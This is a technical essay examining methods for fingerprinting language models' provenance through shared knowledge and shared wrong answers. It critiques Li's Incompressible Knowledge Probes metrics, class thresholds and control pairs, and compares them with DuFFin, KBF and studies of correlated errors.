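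For the revised version, Li ran a new check and removed 89 questions, leaving 1,311. Of these, 59 were about researchers with namesakes, 29 were ambiguous Wikidata questions and one had a wrong answer. The new check flags a researcher only if the namesake has at least 100 citations, so it probably misses some names that Sturb and LawrenceC flagged.

Removing the 89 questions changed the size estimates for leading models by less than 5%, but this doesn't show that the fingerprint would be as stable. Models are more likely to get an ambiguous question "wrong", so ambiguous questions will be more common among joint-wrong questions (those both models got wrong) than in the whole set. There are also far fewer joint-wrong questions, so each one affects the fingerprint more.

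Suppose Heron and Wren get the same 20 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to one of them. Their hallucination similarity (HSS) is 1/20, or 5%. If the subjects of four other questions had famous namesakes that led both models to the same wrong answer, the HSS would be 5/20, or 25%.

It therefore matters whether Li's fingerprint results use the cleaned questions. According to both the revised paper and its code repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), all the paper's results use them. But the fingerprint section still refers to 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6, which was the number before cleaning.

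Nvidia made Nemotron-70B by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B, and Li reports a J of 0.810 and a lift of 6.84 for the pair. Those figures fit if one model knew 55 facts, the other knew 50 and they shared 47. Together they would then know 58 different facts, which gives a J of 47/58, or 0.810. With 400 questions, the overlap expected by chance is 55 × 50/400, or 6.875, which gives a lift of 47/6.875, or 6.84.

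Cleaning removed 89 questions in total, so at least 311 of these 400 remain. For any total from 311 to 396, no whole-number counts give both published figures. Either cleaning removed at most three questions from these two tiers, or the fingerprint results don't use the cleaned set. The second is much more likely, since Li says the flagged questions were concentrated in the harder tiers. The published fingerprints therefore probably include ambiguous questions.

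Pine AI has released the models' results and a list of the 89 questions, so anyone could recalculate the fingerprints independently. But a developer could also train a model to answer the published questions differently, so in a real dispute it would be safer to write new questions and keep them private. Li says the same process can generate a new set in a few hours of computing. Running all 1,400 questions costs between about $0.10 and $3 per model, according to Pine AI.

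### Multiple choice as an alternative

Multiple-choice questions let a tester avoid refusals and grade answers without a judge. *DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to identify models made by modifying another developer's model. It compares the models' answers to knowledge questions, and it also uses a specially trained neural network to compare how they respond to prompts about safety, common sense and mathematics.

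The knowledge questions come mainly from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark of exam-style questions. The researchers grouped them into 14 subjects, such as law, physics and health, and removed any question to which most of the models they wanted to protect gave no valid answer. They then drew the same number of questions at random from each subject. The method worked best with 20 per subject, or 280 in total.

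Each model has to choose an option directly, so its fingerprint is a string of letters such as C, B, A. The researchers compare two models by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where their letters differ. If Heron and Wren differ on 70 of 280 questions, their distance is 70. The test doesn't require an answer key.

Yan and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, they collected nine descendants that other people had fine-tuned or quantized. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen descendant is closer to the original than a randomly chosen unrelated model is. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

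The knowledge questions alone scored 0.97 for Llama, 1.00 for Qwen and 0.89 for Mistral. One table appears to swap the results for the two parts of the method, so these figures follow the paper's text and its other results. Combining both parts gave 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99. The combined scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each part's weight to maximise accuracy on these same models.

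Some failures don't show in the averages. For a Mistral model fine-tuned on code, the knowledge questions scored only 0.10, meaning most unrelated models looked closer to the original than it did, though the combined method still identified it. When the researchers had other AI models reword the questions and replies, as someone trying to hide a model's origin might, the combined score fell to 0.90 for Llama and Mistral and stayed at 1.00 for Qwen.

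Yan and colleagues' method linked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to Qwen2.5-14B, which shows that a fingerprint can survive training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by taking Qwen's weights and training them on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen is the parent and DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher. Yan and colleagues cite the link as evidence that their method can detect distillation, but it doesn't show that the method can identify a teacher. The comparison also included only two other models.

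Multiple choice makes the test simpler and cheaper to run. Every question yields an answer that a program can read, so a cautious model provides as much data as a confident one. The options can also clarify which person or place a question is about. Anyone repeating the test will grade the same replies identically, which isn't guaranteed when a model is the judge.

The main loss is that a shared wrong answer is much weaker evidence. With four options, two models that both choose a wrong one will agree a third of the time even if they choose at random. Some of the questions offer more options, and with ten the rate falls to about 11%. The actual rate may be higher because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the earlier example of museum dates, the rate was only about 2%.

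Exam questions also test reasoning and common knowledge more than rare facts. As models improve, they converge on the correct answers, and the Hamming distance counts a shared correct answer the same as a shared mistake. If two unrelated models each get 90% of the questions right, they can differ on at most 20% of them. A method that worked on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may therefore do much worse on the strongest current models.

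A tester could combine the two designs by asking for founding years and requiring a four-digit answer, even if the model has to guess. A program could grade the replies, refusals would be rare, and each question would have dozens of plausible wrong answers. The tester would still have to check the answer key and look for shared names.

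## Measuring how alike two models' answers are

After marking two models' replies, a tester can measure how similar the replies are with three scores. Jaccard similarity and lift compare the facts the models get right, while hallucination similarity compares their mistakes. Li calculates all three from the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6.

### Calculating the scores

Suppose Heron answers 240 of the 400 questions correctly and Wren answers 220 correctly, including 180 that Heron also got right. Together they answer 240 + 220 − 180 = 280 different questions correctly.

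Jaccard similarity (J) is the share of these facts that both models know:

J = 180 / 280 = 0.64

Lift compares the overlap with the one that chance would produce. Heron knows 60% of all the facts, so if its knowledge had nothing to do with Wren's, it should know about 60% of Wren's 220 facts, or 132:

Lift = 180 / (240 × 220 / 400) = 180 / 132 = 1.36

An overlap of 132 would give a J of 132/328, or 0.40, so a tester should compare the J of 0.64 with 0.40 rather than with zero.

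Neither model knows the remaining 120 facts. Suppose both give a wrong answer to 50 of these questions, and at least one declines each of the other 70. Hallucination similarity (HSS) is the share of the 50 joint-wrong questions on which the two wrong answers are the same. If there are 12 of these:

HSS = 12 / 50 = 0.24

HSS leaves out every question that either model answers correctly or declines, so it usually depends on far fewer questions than J or lift.

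### Why J and lift can mislead

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different companies, but their J of 0.56 is the same as the J for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which are both from OpenAI. Among the 15 leading models Li compared, J was consistently higher within a company than between companies, but it did not distinguish models with a common base from strong models trained independently.

One reason is that some questions are easier than others for every model. Each tier has 200 questions. Suppose Heron's 240 correct answers are 180 in tier 5 and 60 in tier 6, and Wren's 220 are 170 in tier 5 and 50 in tier 6. If the models' knowledge is independent within each tier, they should share 180 × 170/200 = 153 facts in tier 5 and 60 × 50/200 = 15 in tier 6, or 168 in total. Two unrelated models would then have a J of 0.58 and a lift of 1.27.

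Heron and Wren share 180 facts, while the simple calculation predicts 132 and the calculation by tier predicts 168. Even 168 is probably too low, because questions also vary in difficulty within a tier. A lift above 1 is therefore not enough to show that two models are related.

J can also be low for closely related models. If Wren were a small model that knew only 40 facts, and Heron knew all of them, J would be 40/240, or 0.17. Declining a question has the same effect on J as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, have a J of only 0.14, largely because Sonnet 4 declined so many questions.

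Lift works better for the small model, but it has a maximum. Two models can't share more correct answers than the weaker one has, so lift can't exceed the total number of questions divided by the stronger model's number of correct answers. For Heron and Wren, the maximum is 400/240, or 1.67. Because the maximum varies, lifts for strong models can't be compared with lifts for weak ones.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, for example, have a lift of 1.48, while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have a lift of 12.70. The published scores are consistent with the two GPT models getting about 246 facts right each, with 224 in common, and the Llama models getting 27 and 7 right, with 6 in common. With those counts, the highest possible lift is about 1.6 for the GPT pair and 14.8 for the Llama pair.

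A fairer comparison divides the overlap above chance by the maximum possible overlap above chance. Heron and Wren share 48 more facts than chance predicts, out of a possible 88, which gives 0.55. On this scale the GPT pair scores 0.77 and the Llama pair 0.85, although their lifts differ by a factor of almost nine. The Llama score still depends on only six shared facts, and the adjustment doesn't correct for differences in difficulty.

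### Deciding whether two wrong answers match

To calculate HSS, a tester has to decide when two wrong answers are the same. "1913" and "It was founded in 1913" differ as text but give the same date. A program can normalize the replies (convert them to a standard form) before comparing them, for instance by extracting the year or by making the text lowercase and removing punctuation.

Li's definition of HSS refers to "normalized" wrong answers but does not give the normalization rule. The choice of rule hardly matters for dates, but it matters a lot for the 159 questions about researchers, which need two-part answers. Suppose Heron's answer is that a researcher works on databases at MIT, and Wren's is databases at Stanford. If the field and both universities are wrong, a rule that requires both parts to agree would find no match, while a rule that compares only the field would find one.

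The looser rule would produce more matches between related models, but also between unrelated ones. Li's questions cover only 14 fields, so two models guessing at random would name the same field about 7% of the time, and more often if both favour popular fields. In the invented example, six extra chance matches would raise HSS from 12/50 to 18/50, or 0.36, so a threshold is meaningful only with the matching rule used to set it.

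Nemotron-70B and the Llama model it came from share most of their rare facts but few wrong answers. Li attributes the low overlap in wrong answers to post-training changing how they were worded, which suggests that the normalization was fairly strict. If Li is right, matching answers by meaning might have shown more overlap.

The marking also affects which questions enter the calculation. In *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that Claude models earned full marks on researcher questions at a rate about 16 percentage points above the median across vendors, perhaps because Claude tends to volunteer supporting details. This could distort both J and HSS when a tester compares Claude with another company's model. Sturb and LawrenceC expected less distortion when comparing two Claude models, since both have the same style.

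Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, avoid much of this difficulty by asking only for numbers. Their test checks whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. They get the official model to propose obscure facts, then ask it about each one again with different wording or settings. They keep the questions it answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Each topic has a range of acceptable values and a single rule, applied at every stage, for deciding when two numbers match.

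The test counts how often the reseller's model answers differently from the official model. Even a correct answer counts as a difference if the official model consistently gives a wrong one. In a trial with four official models, each repeated 84% to 93% of its own recorded answers, while other models matched 44% to 79% of them. These rates are much higher than typical HSS values because they include correct answers.

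The researchers also allow for a model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose the official model changes 8 of 100 answers when they ask again. Its true rate of change could be higher than 8%, so they use the upper 99% confidence limit, which here is about 17%. They then calculate how likely the reseller's number of mismatches would be at that rate. If 30 of the reseller's answers differed from the official model's, the probability would be well below 1%, and they would conclude that the reseller was using a different model. If only 15 differed, the reseller's model would pass the test.

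Fang and colleagues tried the method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price bracket, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine models. Unlike this method, HSS does not allow for differences between a model's own repeated answers, so those differences could partly explain a low score.

### Li's three classes

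Li uses the scores to sort pairs of models into three classes. The conditions in the main text differ slightly from those in the appendix.

| Class | HSS | Other conditions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 0.30 or more | J of 0.60 or more | The same weights, run differently or lightly post-trained |
| Lineage | 0.10 or more (and below 0.30, in the main text) | J of 0.50 or more (appendix only) | Further training on a common ancestor, or distillation |
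| Retrained | Below 0.10 | At least 15 joint-wrong questions (10 in the appendix) | No more alike than models from different companies |

Heron and Wren, with an HSS of 0.24 and a J of 0.64, would fall into Li's lineage class. That class also includes distillation, so this would not establish that Wren descends from Heron's weights.

Li labels a pair "independent" if it meets none of the conditions, but the name is misleading. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are labelled "independent" only because their J is 0.42, yet they gave the same wrong answer to five of the eight questions they both got wrong, an HSS of 0.63.

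Li advises calling a pair "shared base" only if J, lift and HSS all agree. A high HSS with a low J and lift may come from one common mistake, such as confusing a researcher with a famous namesake. A high J and lift with a low HSS, as with Nemotron-70B, may mean post-training has changed the answers a model gives when it lacks the fact.

Li set the thresholds after observing that pairs of models known to share weights mostly had an HSS of at least 0.30, while pairs from different companies with at least ten joint-wrong questions had a median of 0.05. It's therefore unsurprising that most of these pairs fall on the expected side. A fair test would need pairs that weren't used to set the thresholds.

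They also apply only to open-ended questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions with fixed options, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. By Li's HSS threshold, nearly all of the models would look like copies. The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by a tempting option.

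*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem on a larger scale. On one set of four-option tests, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which fits their close relationship. In a comparison of 349 models, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8 points more.

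More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. If this also holds for open-ended questions, a single HSS threshold would flag too many pairs of strong models, so a tester should take the baseline from unrelated models of similar ability.

### What the scores show within model families

Li applied the test to successive versions of many model families. The table gives a selection. The fourth column shows how many questions both models got wrong and on how many of those they gave the same wrong answer. The last two columns compare the class in Li's results table with the one in Li's prose.

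| Models | J | HSS | Same wrong answer | Class in table | Class in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.56 | 23 of 41 | Shared base | Shared base |
| GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0 of 22 | Retrained | Retrained |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.2 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1 of 11 | Retrained | Retrained |
| GPT-5.2 and 5.3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 of 23 | Retrained | Retrained |
| GPT-5.3 and 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 4 of 48 | Retrained | Retrained |
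| GPT-5.4 and 5.4 Pro | 0.72 | 0.10 | 7 of 69 | Lineage | Lineage |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 8 of 9 | Lineage | Lineage |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 3 of 33 | Retrained | Weak lineage |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 | Retrained | Retrained |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 3 of 7 | Independent | Lineage |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 2 of 15 | Independent | Retrained |
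| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 of 48 | Retrained | Retrained |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 5 of 22 | Independent | Lineage |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 7 of 21 | Lineage | Lineage |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1 of 44 | Retrained | Lineage |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 25 of 49 | Shared base | Lineage |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to more than half of the questions they both got wrong. Across the four steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, there were only 5 matches on 104 questions, about the rate Li found between models from different companies. Li concludes that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 probably came from new training runs, either from scratch or from a substantially changed base, rather than from further training of GPT-5. The low scores are consistent with this, but Nemotron-70B's low HSS suggests that heavy post-training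 could also produce them.

The results for the Pro versions of later models are less clear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro matched on 12 of 42 questions, giving an HSS of 0.29, just below the shared-base threshold. Li nevertheless names them as an example of models that share weights. GPT-5.4 and its Pro version are barely in the lineage class. With one fewer match, their HSS would have been 6/69, or 0.09, and they would have counted as retrained.

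For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Li's evidence also includes Anthropic's description of the newer model as a post-training update. Without that description, eight matches on nine questions would be suggestive, but some could come from ambiguous questions or common misconceptions. The two models also have a lift of 6.56. Both answered few questions correctly, so chance alone would have produced a much smaller overlap.

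All the comparisons between Gemini generations fall into the retrained class. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash matched on 1 of 15 questions, and the Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 matched on 2 of 70. Li also reports in the text an HSS of 0.03 on 35 joint-wrong questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This figure can't come from the current results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only about six wrong answers in these tiers, so it probably comes from an earlier version of the questions or scoring.

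Outside the GPT-5 family, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 have the strongest result among pairs with a reasonable number of joint-wrong questions. Kimi K2.5 was used to help define the tiers, which probably inflates the pair's J more than its HSS. The low HSS for K2 and K2.5 is harder to interpret because Li tested K2.5 in reasoning mode and K2 without it.

### Where the classes disagree

Some disagreements between Li's table and prose arise because the main text and the appendix define lineage differently. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have an HSS of 0.23, which is enough for lineage in the main text, but their J of 0.38 is below the 0.50 that the appendix also requires. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 fail the appendix's definition for the same reason. DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 count as lineage only under the appendix's definition. Under the main text's definitions, their HSS is too high for lineage and their J is too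 low for a shared base.

Other differences between the prose and the table come from updated counts. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the prose gives an HSS of 0.10, from three matching answers on 30 questions. The table adds three questions that both models got wrong with different answers, which lowers the HSS to 0.09 and moves the pair from lineage to retrained. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the prose has one match on 11 questions and the table has two on 15, which raises the HSS above 0.10.

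The Kimi disagreements are too large for either explanation. In the text, Li describes K2, K2.5 and K2.6 as a single lineage, but the table's figures suggest that K2.5 came from a new training run and that K2.6 barely differs from K2.5. Li also places Amazon's Nova and Cohere's Command families in the lineage class, although all four of their pairs in the table are retrained, with HSS values between 0.00 and 0.07.

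Where the two differ, the table is the better guide because it gives the scores behind each class. But a single matching answer can change the class, so the number of matches and the number of questions both models got wrong are more informative than the class itself.

### Wrong answers versus refusals

A tester can also compare how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining, on questions they don't get right. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. If Heron gives 100 wrong answers and declines 60 questions, its rate is 100/160, or about 63%.

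Li calculated how often models gave a wrong answer when they didn't give a correct one, using tiers 5 to 7, and calls this rate a stable signature of the company that made the model. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%, ranging from 3% for some reasoning versions to 28% for some others.

The signature is less stable than this suggests. Rates for larger Gemma and Gemini models ranged from 10% to 90%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10% and Gemini 3 Flash at 35%. OpenAI's rate also fell sharply between GPT-4.1 and the smallest GPT-5 models. A rate of 10% would therefore fit Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro equally well. A reseller might also change the rate just by instructing the model to admit uncertainty.

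The guess rate helps predict whether HSS will be usable. There are 120 facts that neither Heron nor Wren knows. If Heron guesses on 63% of these questions and Wren independently guesses on 67%, they should have about 50 joint-wrong questions. If Wren guessed only 11% of the time, like the average Claude model, there would be about eight. If both models guessed 11% of the time, there would be one or two.

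## How far a match or a mismatch can be trusted

The simplest way to check a provenance test is to run it on models whose parentage is public, as Li did with six pairs. Four of the pairs have at least ten joint-wrong questions, and three of those four had an HSS below 0.10, the minimum for the lineage class. But Li writes in the caption to the results that every pair with enough joint-wrong questions scored at least 0.10.

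| Derived model | Parent in Li's list | J | Lift | HSS | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 6.84 | 0.08 | 1 of 12 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 2.13 | 0.03 | 1 of 29 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | 2.26 | 0.11 | 4 of 35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | 0.33 | 7.88 | 0.04 | 6 of 164 |
| Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 6.32 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
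| Hermes 4 405B | Hermes 3 405B | 0.36 | 8.02 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |

The three low scorers count as retrained under the appendix's definitions. R1-Distill-Llama-70B also falls outside the lineage class because its J is below 0.50.

### Whether the listed parents are the real ones

At least two of the listed parents are wrong. Hermes 3 has 405 billion parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add parameters, so its weights can't have come from a 70-billion-parameter model. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is a much more likely parent.

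The other mistake is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), a paper on a different fingerprinting method, gives the model's documented base as Qwen2.5-32B. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is another reasoning model from the Qwen family. QwQ-32B is therefore at best a sibling, so the low score doesn't show that the test missed a parent.

That leaves three correctly matched pairs with at least ten joint-wrong questions. Even by the looser definition in the main text, the test recognised only one of them. Two misses out of three is a false negative rate of 67%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so these controls neither validate the test nor show that it is useless.

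The test may also have missed a link between Kimi K2 and K2.5, which matched on only 1 of 44 questions, although Li describes them in the text as one lineage. If that description is right, the test failed on a pair with a reasonable number of questions.

The one success is also less clear than it looks. R1-Distill-Llama-70B matched its listed parent, Llama 3.3 70B, on 4 of 35 questions, but it matched Llama 3 70B on 6 of 26 and Llama 3.1 70B on 5 of 16. With counts this small, the order could easily be due to chance, but a tester who picked the highest HSS would have identified the wrong parent model.

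### Why a descendant can look unrelated

Li attributes Nemotron-70B's low HSS to post-training having reworded its wrong answers. That explanation works better for questions about researchers than for questions about dates. Unless the matching rule compared whole sentences, post-training must also have changed some of the answers themselves.

Suppose a model called Heron hasn't learned when a museum opened, and gives 1913 a probability of 6% and 1921 a probability of 5.8%. At temperature 0 it answers 1913 every time. A little further training could put 1921 slightly ahead, and Heron would then answer 1921 every time. If Heron has learned the date of another museum and gives it a probability of 90%, the same training would probably leave that answer alone. A shared wrong answer may be better evidence than a shared right one when a tester finds it, but post-training can remove it more easily.

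Li's remedy is to read J, lift and HSS together. This helps with Nemotron-70B, whose high J and lift are hard to explain without a common origin, but not with the other two correct pairs. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and its parent have a J of 0.32 and a lift of 2.26, both lower than the J of 0.42 and lift of 3.19 for Mistral Medium 3.1 and Mistral Large, which Li classes as retrained.

The R1-Distill-Qwen pair is even harder to tell apart from a retrained pair. Its J is 0.325, its lift 7.88 and its HSS 0.04. The figures for Mistral Nemo 12B and Mistral Small 24B, which Li classes as retrained, are 0.324, 8.03 and 0.07. Requiring all three measures to agree should reduce false matches but will also miss more real descendants.

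Li states that the fingerprints "survive fine-tuning and distillation". The Nemotron-70B results support the claim about fine-tuning, at least for correct answers. The claim about distillation is largely untested. Li compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with the Llama family that supplied its weights, but the published tables don't compare it with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

Wu and colleagues sampled the first token of DeepSeek-V3's replies to a set of prompts and checked how often smaller models preferred the same token. R1-Distill-Llama-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts and Llama 3.1 8B on 69%, so distillation seems to have moved the student towards DeepSeek. However, two Qwen3 models agreed on 86% and an InternLM model on 85%, and none of them is an R1 distillation, so a tester who ranked the models by agreement would have wrongly identified these as the distilled ones.

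### What quantization does to the answers

A reseller or a startup may run a quantized copy of a model, so a tester needs to know how much mismatch quantization could cause. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three common quantization methods at several levels of precision. Quantized models usually recalled fewer facts, though the overall loss was modest, and smaller models within a family lost more. Lower precision did not always worsen recall, and occasionally a quantized model did better than the original.

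These results are for total recall, which could stay the same while individual answers changed. For example, if a model started getting ten questions wrong but got ten others right by chance, its fingerprint would change even though its score did not.

Wu and colleagues compared models with their own quantized copies. Their fingerprint is a list of a model's most likely next tokens after each of 250 prompts, and they measure similarity by the Jaccard overlap of the lists. An 8-bit copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a similarity of 0.92 to the original, and a 4-bit copy 0.85. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a similarity of 0.82 to its original. The full-precision Instruct model had a similarity of 0.81 to the base model it came from, so 4-bit quantization can change this fingerprint almost as much as instruction tuning does. Nobody has published the same comparison for rare wrong answers,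 which are probably more fragile.

### How many questions a mismatch needs

Suppose Heron and Wren both get the same 15 questions wrong and never give the same wrong answer. Their HSS is zero, but if their true match rate were 18%, they would still have about a 5% chance of no matches in 15 questions. At the 95% confidence level, the result rules out only match rates above 18%.

For *n* questions with no matches, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The same reasoning gives bounds for pairs with a few matches. The table lists these bounds for some of the pairs that Li classifies as retrained.

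| Pair | Same wrong answer | HSS | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and 5.2 | 1 of 11 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3 and 5.4 | 4 of 48 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0 of 22 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 and 5.3 | 0 of 23 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 70 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 0 of 38 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

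The lineage class starts at a match rate of 0.10, so only the last two results rule it out. None of the four steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rules it out on its own. Pooling the four steps gives 5 matches on 104 questions and an upper bound just under 0.10, but this assumes the match rate was the same at every step and counts a question again each time it recurs. A pair with no matches needs at least 29 joint-wrong questions to bring the upper bound below 0.10.

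Even an upper bound below 0.10 on the match rate doesn't rule out descent, because descendants may match their parents less often than that. Nemotron Super 49B matched its parent on 1 of 29 questions. If descendants typically match 4% of the time after post-training and unrelated models match 2% of the time, a tester would need about 400 questions that both models get wrong to detect the difference reliably. Li's fingerprint has only 400 questions in total, and strong models get most of them right, so too few would remain.

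Li calls the individual verdicts "suggestive, not conclusive" because the counts are small. For closed models, "no evidence of shared weights" would describe most of the low scores better than "retrained".

### A match that luck doesn't explain

False matches are also possible. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 got the same 21 questions wrong, and on eight of them they gave the same wrong answer. To class two models as sharing a base, Li requires an HSS of 0.30 and a J of 0.60. This pair has an HSS of 0.38 but just misses the second threshold, with a J of 0.59. Li says the pair merits follow-up, but that there are too few questions to rule out an innocent explanation.

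Chance is one innocent explanation that probably doesn't account for the matches between GPT-5 and Grok-4. Pairs of models from different companies have a mean HSS of 0.02 when both models answered at least ten of the same questions wrongly. If GPT-5 and Grok-4 had a 2% chance of matching on each question, the probability of eight or more matches would be about 4 in a billion. Li screened roughly 14,000 pairs from different companies, so some unlikely results would be expected, but not one this unlikely.

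The result depends heavily on the 2% figure, though. The last column below assumes that all 14,000 pairs also had 21 joint-wrong questions.

| Chance of a match on each question | Chance of 8 or more matches in 21 | Expected number of such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 in a billion | 0.00006 |
| 5% | 4 in a million | 0.06 |
| 10% | 6 in 10,000 | about 9 |

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but a modest tendency for strong models to make the same mistakes would be a good one. The 2% average covers all sorts of pairs, including weak models that guess at hundreds of questions. GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered more than half of the 400 correctly and declined many of the rest. The questions that both answered wrongly may include an unusual number with a source of shared error, such as a mistaken web page, a better-known namesake or an error in the answer key. More questions of the same kind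 would not settle the matter, because they would have the same problems.

GPT-5's other matches also count against a special link with Grok-4. GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 5 of 12 questions, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on 7 of 21, and as Z.ai's GLM-5 Turbo on 7 of 29. If these matches and the one with Grok-4 all meant copying, GPT-5 would have close ties to models from four rival companies.

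Yet GPT-5 had no matches with GPT-4.1 on 38 questions and none with GPT-5.1 on 22. Popular mistakes don't explain this well, because GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it doesn't know and should have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. The matching rule may depend on wording. If so, two models that both reply with only a year would match, but a model that puts the same year in a sentence would match neither, and HSS would partly measure how tersely a model answers. Li has released the models' replies, so someone could test this by extracting the years and comparing them again.

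### ERNIE and Llama 3.1

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared wrong answers with several other models. It matched Llama 3 70B on 6 of 12 questions, GPT-4o on 6 of 13, Mistral Small on 6 of 15 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max on 5 of 14. Li reads this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE on a mixture of other models' outputs.

That could be true, but the four high scores may not be independent evidence. If ERNIE made the same six mistakes each time, a single source, such as an error-filled web page or dataset, could explain all four. Some of the models paired with ERNIE also match each other. Llama 3 70B gave the same wrong answer as Mistral Small on 3 of 12 questions and as Qwen-Max on 3 of 13.

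A tester could separate the two explanations by checking which mistakes ERNIE shares with which models. If it shares the same few mistakes with all the other models, a common source is more likely. If it shares some mistakes only with Llama and others only with GPT-4o, and few other models make them, training on several models' outputs is more likely.

Llama 3.1 70B is a more extreme case. It has an HSS of at least 0.20 with 15 models that Li lists under other companies, including Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 Max. Li's explanation is that many developers used Llama 3.1 to generate training data, so its mistakes spread to their models.

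But the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI released both in 2023, more than a year before Meta released Llama 3.1, so they can't have learned from its outputs. Meta might have trained on text that the OpenAI models wrote, or all three might have learned the mistakes from the same web pages.

Llama 3.1 70B's published error rates also imply that it answered only about 18 of the 400 questions wrong. Each of the 15 comparisons uses 10 to 16 of those wrongly answered questions. If four of the 18 have a popular wrong answer, they could raise Llama's HSS with every model that tends to guess.

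Caution may make this worse. A model that declines most questions it can't answer will mainly give wrong answers when it has some reason to be confident, such as having read the wrong date somewhere. Its few mistakes are therefore more likely than random guesses to come from a source that other models share. Several models that recur among the outliers, such as Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 4 and the Claude models, decline many questions.

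### Independent models often make the same mistakes

Researchers noticed such patterns in earlier models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were correlated, and grouped the models into a taxonomy on that basis. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models answered questions that other models had written about things that don't exist. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families chose the "correct" answer 54% of the time on average, well above chance. Those models are now old, but the result shows that models can agree on an invention without any of them having copied it.

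*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the most thorough measurement of how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

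There were about 3,000 questions, roughly 22% of the set, that both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 got wrong, and the two models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. According to the paper, they had no publicly known connection. Common misconceptions could hardly produce agreement that close. Both names may refer to the same model, or the leaderboard's records may have been mixed up.

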